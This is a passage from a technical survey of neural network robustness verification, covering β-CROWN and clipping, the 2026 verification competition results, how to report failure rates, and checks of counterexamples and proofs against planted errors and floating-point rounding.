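When h2 is split, plain bound propagation can use h2 = z2 in the active case but cannot enforce the condition z2 ≥ 0, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains. A linear program can include that condition as a constraint. For example, at radius 0.2, the margin in the active case is −3·x1 + 5·x2 − 0.4. Its highest value in the square is 3.0, at (0.2, 0.8), but h2 is inactive there, so that point is outside the active case.

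Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, includes the condition in the bound by adding β·(x1 − x2) to the expression, where β ≥ 0. Since x1 − x2 is never negative when h2 is active, this term cannot lower the expression at any input in this case, so the new expression's maximum is still a valid upper bound. With β = 3, the bound falls to 1.2. With β = 5, the expression becomes 2·x1 − 0.4 and the bound is 0.8, the true maximum for this case. The program adjusts α and β together by gradient steps.

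Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with the split conditions, if the limits on the hidden units stay fixed. They also prove that the method is complete when it splits units. If a case contains no inputs, its bound improves without limit as β grows, so the method can discard it.

Bounds that are quick to compute allow many more splits. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with an earlier method that solved a linear program for each case, using the same rule in both to choose which units to split. On 100 properties of one CIFAR-10 network, the earlier method examined an average of 1,021 cases in 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%. β-CROWN was faster partly because it ran on a graphics processor, which the linear program solver could not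 use.

Splitting also does more than a tighter relaxation alone. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with later ones from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, for one digit classifier at radius 0.3:

| Method | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| CROWN, without splitting | 1.0% |
| Semidefinite relaxation (SDP-FO) | 43.4% |
| Joint relaxation of several units (PRIMA) | 44.5% |
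| β-CROWN with splitting | 70.5% |
| β-CROWN with splitting and cuts (BICCOS) | 76.0% |
| Upper limit, from images that PGD could not break | 76.5% |

A semidefinite relaxation describes products of variables as well as sums, and is often tighter than a linear one. However, one such relaxation took more than 20 hours per image, compared with 21 seconds for β-CROWN in 2021.

The cuts in the table are extra inequalities that every relevant input satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. BICCOS finds them while it splits. Like NeuralSAT's rules, they record combinations of active and inactive units that cannot give a counterexample. Unlike those rules, they are inequalities, so they can also tighten the bounds in other cases.

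### Clipping and other recent work

The main addition to α,β-CROWN in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. When a linear bound is too low to prove the whole region safe, Clip-and-Verify uses it to prove that the part where the bound is positive is safe, so the program only has to examine the rest.

In the example network at radius 0.17, the linear bound fails only where 3·x1 + 31·x2 ≤ 14.36. Within the square, this requires x1 ≤ 0.343 and x2 ≤ 0.441. In the remaining box, x1 is less than x2, so h2 is inactive and the margin is at least 0.26. This proves the property without any splitting.

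Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their other version, complete clipping, uses the inequalities directly to tighten the limits on individual hidden units. Earlier versions of the verifier usually computed these limits once and kept them fixed, because recomputing them for every case takes too long. In one network, a full recomputation could take 10 seconds per case, while updating the limits for a smaller box took 0.3 seconds.

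Complete clipping always reduced the number of cases in their tests on input splitting, but it did not always save time:

| Benchmark | Cases before | Cases after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 169 |
| Neural networks in computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 2,846 |

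Clipping helped most on hard problems. For one controller of a simulated quadrotor, only complete clipping finished within the three-day limit, taking about 29 hours. On a benchmark of 200 properties of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number proved from 121 to 131. At most 168 of the properties can be true, so up to 37 more may be provable.

Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier's team described the same seven published components for the 2026 competition as for the previous one. Much of the other work in 2026 applied bound propagation to new problems. Li and colleagues treat α,β-CROWN as a general tool for bounding any function built from simple operations, including sines, products and the equations of a physical system. For example, an engineer can prove that a controller is stable by using a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must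 fall at every step. The verifier bounds the change in that quantity over a box of possible states. *GEAR* (2026) uses bound propagation to solve general nonlinear optimisation problems. *E-Globe* (2026) narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the minimum until it is within a tolerance, an idea also used in Sherlock.

Memory limits the size of the networks that α,β-CROWN can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. They tried two ways of dividing the work between two graphics processors. Splitting the calculation halved the peak memory but forced them to use interval arithmetic for some hidden units, which made the bounds on a six-layer network worse by more than 700. Splitting only the stored weights, and reassembling each layer when the program used it, left the bounds identical and reduced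 peak memory by 34% to 39%. During branch and bound, however, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights, because the program stores separate slopes for individual units.

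## Running search and proof together

Running both an attack and a bound computation settles more inputs than either method alone, because an attack can only disprove a property and a bound can only prove it. Most current verifiers combine them, starting with the methods that need the least computation and passing only the unsettled inputs to slower ones.

### The working order

1. State the property: the seed, the radius, the right label and any limits on the inputs.
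2. Run the network on the seed, then attack it.
3. If the attack fails, compute a quick bound on each margin.
4. If a bound is too low, split the problem into cases or give it to an exact solver.
5. Stop at a time limit fixed in advance.
6. Report the input as broken, proved or undecided.

The property comes first because every later verdict depends on its exact wording. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, search only the part of the square in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Without this condition, a solver could return an adversarial input that no image file can contain. They also count a seed as broken, without any search, if the network already mislabels it.

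The attack runs before the proof because a counterexample disproves the property, which a verifier might otherwise spend its whole time limit trying to prove. A failed attack can still help, since BaB-Attack searches around the inputs that almost succeeded.

Quick bounds come next because they can settle most inputs. On a digit network trained with a provable bound, Tjeng and colleagues' solver finished more than 95% of the images at radius 0.1 without splitting, and the hardest image needed 1,387 cases. On a network of the same design trained on PGD images, the solver finished 90% of the images within about 200 cases each, but one image in a hundred needed more than 20,000. The time limit keeps a few such images from using most of the computing time.

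According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. If none is a counterexample, it runs a coarse analysis, then a tighter one, and finally an exact one where possible.

In the example network, the radius decides which step settles the question:

| Radius | Attack | Lower bound from separate limits | Linear bound | After splitting on h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
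| 0.10 | Fails | 0.4, proved | – | – |
| 0.15 | Fails | −0.1 | 0.1, proved | – |
| 0.17 | Fails | −0.3 | −0.02 | 0.04, proved |
| 0.20 | Ten random starts succeed 74% of the time | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 at (0.6, 0.4), broken |

At radius 0.2, the later steps matter only if the attack happens to miss the adversarial input. In that case, neither bound determines whether one exists, but the split finds it.

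### Reporting the result

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 inputs and runs each step on all the unsettled inputs before starting the next. The figures in this case are invented:

| After this step | Broken | Proved | Undecided | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 290 | 0 | 710 | 29% to 100% |
| Quick bounds | 290 | 400 | 310 | 29% to 60% |
| Splitting, up to the time limit | 300 | 620 | 80 | 30% to 38% |

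The result to report is a failure rate between 30% and 38% on these inputs. If an engineer reported only that 71% of the inputs survived the attack, or only that 62% were proved robust, the statement would be true, but a reader could mistake the figure for the network's actual robustness.

Every method found the undecided inputs hard, and they may fail more or less often than the rest. Leaving them out would therefore give an unfair estimate of the failure rate, 300 out of 920, or 32.6%. If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample from a larger source, sampling error widens the range to about 27% to 41% at 95% confidence.

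The width of the range depends on the tools as well as the network. Tjeng and colleagues ran their method on the same digit network with three different MILP solvers:

| Solver | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (commercial) | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| Cbc (open source) | 4.30% | 4.82% |
| GLPK (open source) | 3.50% | 7.30% |

A report should therefore give the solver, time limit, hardware, radius and attack settings, and say how many of the broken inputs the network mislabelled even without any change. Anyone with more computing time can then rerun the undecided inputs, which can only narrow the range.

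### What each step settled in the 2026 competition

The regular track of the 2026 verification competition had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote one of the entrants, SuperSimple, as a minimal baseline. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the instance. Its results show how far these first steps go without the later ones.

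| Program (place) | Broken | Proved | Wrong | Undecided | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 | 208 | 93.8% |
| vibecheck (2nd) | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 | 265 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 | 694 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 998 | 1,639 | 94 | 642 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 1,007 | 544 | 14 | 1,808 | 46.0% |

The "wrong" column includes answers that lacked a required counterexample, and the "undecided" column includes instances that a program did not attempt or could not run.

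Roughly, SuperSimple's attack settled 30% of the instances, its quick bounds settled another 16%, and α,β-CROWN settled a further 48%, mostly with more elaborate methods. This left about 6% unsettled.

These totals understate how well the simple attack did. SuperSimple has no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks, including one on which seven other programs settled every instance, so some of its failures probably weren't due to the difficulty of the problems. On the other 16, it found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. Most of that difference comes from two benchmarks that test the verifiers themselves: SoundnessBench, which has planted counterexamples, and a set of networks that encode logic puzzles. On the remaining 14, SuperSimple found 973 and α,β-CROWN found 992.

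But SuperSimple proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on the same 16 benchmarks (544 versus 1,607). A leading program therefore differs from a basic one mainly in its ability to prove properties, at least on the settled instances. The undecided instances could still contain counterexamples that PGD misses.

These shares would not carry over to an ordinary test set, because the competition favours hard cases. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmarks based on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, so SuperSimple proved nothing on either. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 instances without a graphics processor, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so it may be sufficient for networks of that kind.

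The sentence classification benchmark safeNLP also makes up a large share of the totals, with 1,080 of the 3,373 instances and 662 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 counterexamples. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it because the official score gives every benchmark equal weight, and penalties for 86 wrong answers on safeNLP reduced NeuralSAT's score there to zero.

### A verifier written with Claude Code

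Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the second-placed program, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The program combines known techniques: bound propagation with adjustable slopes, MILP, and zonotopes and star sets, two kinds of geometric shapes that enclose a layer's possible outputs. It also has its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, which its developers describe as "maybe new".

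vibecheck settled 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which draws on a series of research papers going back to 2018. It had the highest score, alone or jointly, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its largest shortfall was on traffic sign networks whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. A year earlier, NeuralSAT had taken second place and PyRAT third, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

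The result shows that a small team with an AI coding agent can now reach most of the best verifier's performance on these benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar networks, because many of the benchmarks return from earlier years and every team can adjust its program to them. Bak also proposed three of the benchmarks and co-wrote the competition report.

### How close attacks come to the exact distance

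In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to finding the smallest change that fools a digit classifier with 72 hidden units. For each of ten images, they tried to make the network output each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 problems. They ran the attack on each problem and then used Reluplex to find the size of the smallest successful change to within 0.001.

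With L-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems. On these, the adversarial inputs found by the attack were 0.042 away on average, while the nearest ones were 0.038 away. The nearest input was closer by an average of 11.6% per problem, but in many cases it was 30% or 40% closer. The attack had followed the gradient to a local optimum. Starting it from random nearby points did not help much, but starting it with a small step towards the nearest adversarial input did.

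When the attack did badly on one target digit for an image, it often did badly on the others too, so attacking the same image with several targets is a weaker check than it appears.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether training on PGD images produces real robustness or merely defeats the attack used in training. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished for both networks, this training raised the average exact distance to the nearest adversarial input from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can find a closer adversarial input on those problems. But on seven of the 35, the nearest adversarial input was an average of 12.8% closer after the training.

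In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a much larger comparison. They used about 2,250 test images from each of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, and nine networks per dataset, covering three designs and three training methods. For every image and network, they ran seven attacks, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and plain random noise, and kept the closest adversarial input the attacks found. They then used Tjeng and colleagues' solver to compute the exact distance to the nearest one that exists. The main runs took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

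With the strongest attack settings, the shortest of the seven distances was on average 4.09% longer than the exact distance on MNIST and 2.21% longer on CIFAR-10. Faster settings gave similar figures, 4.65% and 2.04%. On CIFAR-10, the error was smaller than one step of an 8-bit pixel value for 98% of the images. A straight-line formula could also predict the exact distance from the attack's distance very accurately.

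Marro and Lombardi suggest that a strong pool of attacks could replace a verifier when proof takes too much computation and nobody needs a guarantee. Their evidence supports this only for small networks, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Even the normally trained ones classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They also left out the images for which the solver did not find the exact distance, an average of 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10. If those images are hard for attacks too, the true errors are larger than reported. Jordan and colleagues measured a much larger gap using the Carlini–Wagner attack alone.

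### Small errors in distance, large errors in the failure rate

An attack that overestimates the distance by a few percent can still give a badly wrong failure rate, because the rate depends on which side of the radius each distance falls. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their exact solver on four networks that classify digits, all of the same design but each trained for a different radius. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding those that the network mislabelled from the start.

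| Radius | Mislabelled unchanged | Failure rate by PGD | Exact failure rate | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD usually succeeded when the nearest adversarial input was well inside the radius and often failed when it was close to the edge. Tjeng and colleagues explain that fewer starting points tend to lead to an adversarial input in the latter case.

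The example network shows the same effect. Its nearest adversarial input is at distance 0.175. A random start succeeds 12.5% of the time at radius 0.2 but 9.9% of the time at radius 0.18, so the chance that ten starts all fail rises from 26% to 35%. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't, by training it so that as many adversarial inputs as possible lie just inside the radius.

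Quick proofs can underestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial input by much more than attacks overestimate it. On small digit classifiers with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best lower bound from four quick methods was less than half the exact L-infinity distance. At that ratio, these methods could prove a network robust only to a radius of about 0.05 when it was actually robust to 0.1. When an attack and a quick bound leave a wide gap on a network like this, most of the gap probably comes from the bound.

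### Attacked and proved accuracy on CIFAR-10

Researchers can narrow this gap by training networks to be easier to prove robust. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained classifiers with a method that lowers a provable bound on the error, and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues give the proved accuracy and the number of timeouts. Adding the two gives the highest accuracy the network could have at that radius, if the timeouts were the only undecided images:

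| Network | Radius | Accuracy on unchanged images | Proved accuracy | Proved plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| Wider version | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| Seven-layer | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| Wider version | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |

At radius 8/255, the gap between the share of images that survived the search and the share with a proof is only 1.3 percentage points, and the low accuracy is the larger problem. At 2/255, the gap is 6.6 points for the narrower network and 14.3 for the wider one. The narrower network has higher proved accuracy, but more of the wider network's images survived the search. The ranges between these two shares overlap for the two networks, so the results do not show which is more robust.

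Proved accuracy has risen considerably. The CIFAR-10 networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested had a proved accuracy of 49.8% at radius 2/255 and 22.4% at 8/255.

The gap between the failure rate found by search and the upper limit set by proof tends to be wider for networks trained only to resist attacks. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each image could be successfully attacked for their digit network trained with a provable bound. For a network of the same design trained on PGD images, they could show only that the failure rate at radius 0.1 was between 4.21% and 7.21%.

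### Sampling when a proof is out of reach

When a network is too large for any verifier, an engineer can run it on random inputs from the region. If all n inputs get the right label, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that adversarial inputs fill less than about 3/n of the region. With 10,000 inputs, that is 0.03%.

In the example network at radius 0.2, adversarial inputs fill 1/120 of the square. The chance that 100 random inputs all miss them is (119/120)^100, or about 43%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 360 random inputs. At radius 0.18, adversarial inputs fill about 1/2,430 of the square, and 100 random inputs all miss them about 96% of the time.

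Conformal prediction uses random samples to bound the output. Suppose an engineer draws 99 random inputs from the square and records the lowest margin. The margin of a hundredth input drawn the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so the chance that it is lower than all the others is at most 1%. This holds for any network. NNV and its Python successor n2v both offer conformal methods. Ladner and colleagues write that NNV's conformal methods scale better to large networks but give only probabilistic guarantees.

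The 1% applies only to inputs drawn at random. In the example network, there is a 44% chance that all 99 margins are positive, so an engineer could correctly report a positive bound that holds for at least 99% of new random inputs on average. An attacker who sends (0.6, 0.4) isn't drawing at random, so the bound does not apply. The probability also applies only to the region and distribution the engineer sampled. If the real disturbances come from a dirty lens, the engineer can infer little about them from a guarantee for uniform noise.

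Confidence levels also allow some errors. An engineer who makes a 95% confidence statement about each of 1,000 seeds should be prepared for as many as 50 to be false. Even a true statement may be too weak for a system in constant use. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, a failure chance of one in 10,000 per image means about 11 failures an hour.

Sampling is most informative when the region has few input variables. The competition entrant SobolBox spreads its samples evenly over the region, improves the most promising ones with an optimiser, and returns "proved" if all the outputs it finds satisfy the property. Ladner and colleagues call these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox settled all 92 instances correctly on two benchmarks with two and four input variables, but gave two wrong answers on another with five. On safeNLP, with 30 input variables, it found only 203 of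 the 662 counterexamples, while SuperSimple's gradient attack found all of them. The 20-second time limit on safeNLP may explain part of the difference.

Sampling therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, while gradient attacks are a better test against a deliberate attacker. The report should count inputs that passed only a sampling test as undecided, and give the number of samples and the distribution they were drawn from. In the invented case above, sampling around the 80 undecided inputs could add useful information, but the range would stay at 30% to 38% unless a sample caused a failure.

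### How large a network a verifier can handle

Verifiers have become much faster on small networks. In 2017, Reluplex spent 110 hours on one ACAS Xu property and timed out on four of the 45 networks. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, which include that property, within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

No single number of parameters marks the limit today. The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN settled on six benchmarks:

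| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators with a second network that judges the image | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, mostly +1 and −1 weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45, all broken |
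| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network had the best result, and the smallest had one of the worst. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few hidden units undecided. No program proved any of the traffic sign properties. The proposers of the image benchmarks also chose their instances in different ways, so the shares are not comparable measures of difficulty.

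Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and pass the results through a smooth function, so fixing units as active or inactive no longer leaves a linear problem. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers and three attention heads. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced the standard layer normalisation with a simpler component. The networks classify about 60% of unchanged images correctly, and the radius is only 1/255. α,β-CROWN completed the most proofs, with 123, followed by vibecheck with 111 and PyRAT with 70.

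One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances. This may be an advance, but the benchmark could not reveal an incorrect proof, because its proposers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial inputs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Until another program confirms the remaining 77 proofs, it is safer to count only 123 instances as proved.

Some of the image generators are larger transformers, but they have only five inputs to vary, so a verifier can divide the input region into small boxes. This shortcut does not work for sentences. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. One of the two datasets concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human. To define each region, the proposers reworded a sentence in several ways, ran the versions through the language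 model and took the smallest box containing the results. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 662.

Each of those proofs covers only the small network, not the language model. It holds for every point in the box, but it doesn't guarantee that a new rewording of the sentence will land there. For language models of the size now in use, an engineer can search for failures and use sampling to estimate how often they occur, but none of these competition results comes close to a proof about the whole model.

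## Checking counterexamples and proofs

Reported counterexamples and proofs can both be wrong. A counterexample is invalid if the network labels it correctly, which a single run will show. A proof may come from a faulty program, or may hold for an idealised network but not for the software people actually use. A false proof can go unnoticed until somebody finds an input that contradicts it.

### Counterexamples that fail when rerun

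Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so solvers treat a condition as met if it is violated by less than a small tolerance, such as one millionth. The input a solver finds also tends to be where two scores tie, so an error in the last digits can change the label.

At radius 0.17499, the example network's lowest margin is 0.00008, at the point (0.57499, 0.42501). This margin is positive, so the network is robust at this radius. But a solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 would treat the margin as zero and report the point as a counterexample.

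Running a counterexample in the software that will be deployed is a quick way to check it. If the network labels the input correctly, the property remains undecided. The input is still close to being misclassified, so an attack can continue from there. Requiring a margin slightly below zero, as Bastani and colleagues did to allow for pixel rounding, makes counterexamples less likely to fail this check.

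A program can also find a valid counterexample but record it incorrectly. A last-minute bug in Agate, which came last in the 2026 competition, corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. On the sentence benchmark safeNLP, 662 properties are false, and Ladner and colleagues list 661 wrong answers from Agate. Most of Agate's verdicts there were probably right, but they earned no credit because the submitted inputs did not support them.

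### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states that by 2025 the competition's organisers ignored the outputs that programs reported and computed their own. But earlier editions also accepted inputs that missed the property's conditions by up to a fixed tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues explain that loosening the conditions was a problem because the enlarged region may contain a counterexample even when the original region does not. One program could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample to the looser version, and both answers could count as correct.

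In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy the original conditions exactly. They ran the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sorted the results into classes. In the example network, the rule would work as follows:

| Radius | Submitted input | Distance from the seed | Margin | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.2 | Correct |
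| 0.17499 | (0.57499, 0.42501) | 0.17499 | 0.00008 | Correct with tolerance |
| 0.17499 | (0.57501, 0.42499) | 0.17501 | −0.00008 | Incorrect |

The last input changes the label but lies just outside the square. The middle input lies inside the square, and its output misses the condition by less than the permitted 0.0001. It earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a program that proved the property. They kept this tolerance on outputs because two correct implementations of a network can differ in the last digits, so an exact rule would penalise some valid counterexamples close to a tie.

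Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds its results, so an input very close to a tie might pass in one version of the software and fail in another. Fixing the version makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on the software. An engineer should therefore rerun counterexamples in the software that will be deployed, even if they have passed in a reference program.

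### Planted counterexamples

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no other program found a counterexample to contradict them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The 2026 competition used the same benchmark, which is a further reason for caution about the 77 proofs that only ACT reported.

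Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks on random data, with 20 seeds for each network. For half the seeds, they picked a point near the edge of the region around each one and trained the network to mislabel that point by a small margin, while also training it to resist PGD. They planted nothing around the other seeds, so developers could not assume that every property was false.

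The trained networks mislabelled all 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues then attacked each region with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples in regions where every attack had failed.

The attacks found no counterexample for about 79% of the seeds that had one, despite running up to five million PGD steps per seed. This shows that a network can withstand a very strong attack without being robust. The 79% figure is not an estimate of how often strong attacks fail on ordinary networks, because the training was designed to hide these counterexamples.

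The planted inputs are hard to find because they lie very close to inputs with the right label. In one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, the average distance from a planted input to the nearest correctly labelled input was about 0.00026. A cube centred on a planted input and extending that far in each direction would fill about 1/10^82 of the region, so random sampling would have almost no chance of hitting it.

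### False proofs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the benchmark with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They tested two versions of Marabou, and ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT once splitting units and once splitting inputs. The table converts their percentages into numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 planted) | Tanh units (18 planted) | Vision transformers (20 planted) |
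|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | Not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | Not supported |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library both verifiers used to compute bounds. The bug affected average-pooling layers, which replace each block of values with its average. The stride of such a layer is the distance from the start of one block to the start of the next. With six values in a row and blocks of three, a stride of 3 gives two averages, while a stride of 1 gives four. auto_LiRPA always treated the stride as equal to the block width, so it silently returned invalid bounds when the two differed. The library's developers used test cases from SoundnessBench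 to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's solver for quadratic programs.

No verifier returned a false proof on the remaining 148 planted counterexamples, 137 of which were in plain ReLU networks without pooling. This is reassuring about the most heavily used parts of these programs, but a verifier also passed the test if it ran out of time. The verifiers falsified few of the planted properties and left most undecided.

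The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. The simple PGD attack in SuperSimple found no counterexamples, while vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. This shows that verifiers can find many counterexamples when gradient attacks fail, although the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and knew how its networks were made. Ladner and colleagues list eight wrong answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, but the totals do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

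SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, tests verifiers with logic puzzles. Its author generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, and encoded each as a network, so the correct verdict is known in advance. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers directly to score future competitions.

### Proofs about real numbers

Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the deployed network. Most verifiers assume the network computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the output. For example, with three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) − 100 gives 0 because 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, while (100 − 100) + 0.4 gives 0.4.

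At radius 0.17, the lowest margin in the example network is 0.04, at (0.57, 0.43). Suppose a deployed version stores every number, including the inputs, to one decimal place. It rounds this input to (0.6, 0.4), computes a margin of −0.2 and returns the wrong label. The proof is correct for the real-number network but not for this version. Ordinary software keeps many more digits, so rounding usually matters only when the margin is tiny.

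Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such failures in networks trained to classify digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They took 32 images from each dataset that Tjeng and colleagues' verifier had verified as robust, and darkened each one until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched for adversarial inputs with the networks' convolutional layers computed by each of five methods from the same software library.

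The search found adversarial inputs in 82 of the 320 cases where the verifier had declared that none existed. One fast computation method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 successes in 64 cases, compared with 50 in 256 for the other four methods combined. The images were chosen because their proofs were fragile, so these rates do not mean that a quarter of all robustness proofs are false.

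Looser verifiers offered some accidental protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened versions, because its bounds were too loose to verify such borderline cases. This protection failed on a network that Jia and Rinard built themselves. CROWN certified it as robust, but they found adversarial inputs under all five methods of computation.

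### The dispute over deployed networks

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers have the wrong target. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds cover every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, even for adding a list of numbers.

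Eight verifiers were tested on networks deliberately built to behave differently depending on the numerical environment. These networks labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. In one case, changing only the number of images processed at once switched the network between these accuracies. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

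One of those networks behaved normally in all eight environments Szász and colleagues tried, so its hidden behaviour remained theoretical. They argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because it is very hard to list every order of operations a complex system might use. Another network, which all the verifiers also missed, misbehaved when its numerical precision changed.

These results matter most to an engineer who receives a network from someone else. They show how far a deployed network can depart from the real-number version if its supplier intends it to, but not how often this happens by accident. Jia and Rinard's experiment with fixed, normally trained networks is better evidence about accidents, and it found failures only where proofs were fragile.

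Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, whose developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. That claim answers the objection only if the deployed network uses the precision and order of operations that the analysis covers. Szász and colleagues also reject the suggestion that verifiers should compute with more digits, because a more accurate calculation would still describe the real-number network rather than the deployed one.

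### Safety margins, outward rounding and quantised networks

The simplest precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary. An engineer could prove robustness at radius 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the numerical error may be much larger in some networks, and whoever supplies the network can enlarge it by scaling the network's scores. If the engineer trained the network, comparing the proved margin with the differences between implementations is still useful. If two implementations never differ by more than 0.00001 on thousands of inputs, rounding is unlikely to overturn a proved margin of 0.04.

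Outward rounding gives a stronger guarantee. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. With two digits, for example, it stores one third as the interval from 0.33 to 0.34. This makes the bounds slightly wider, so a few properties may go unproved.

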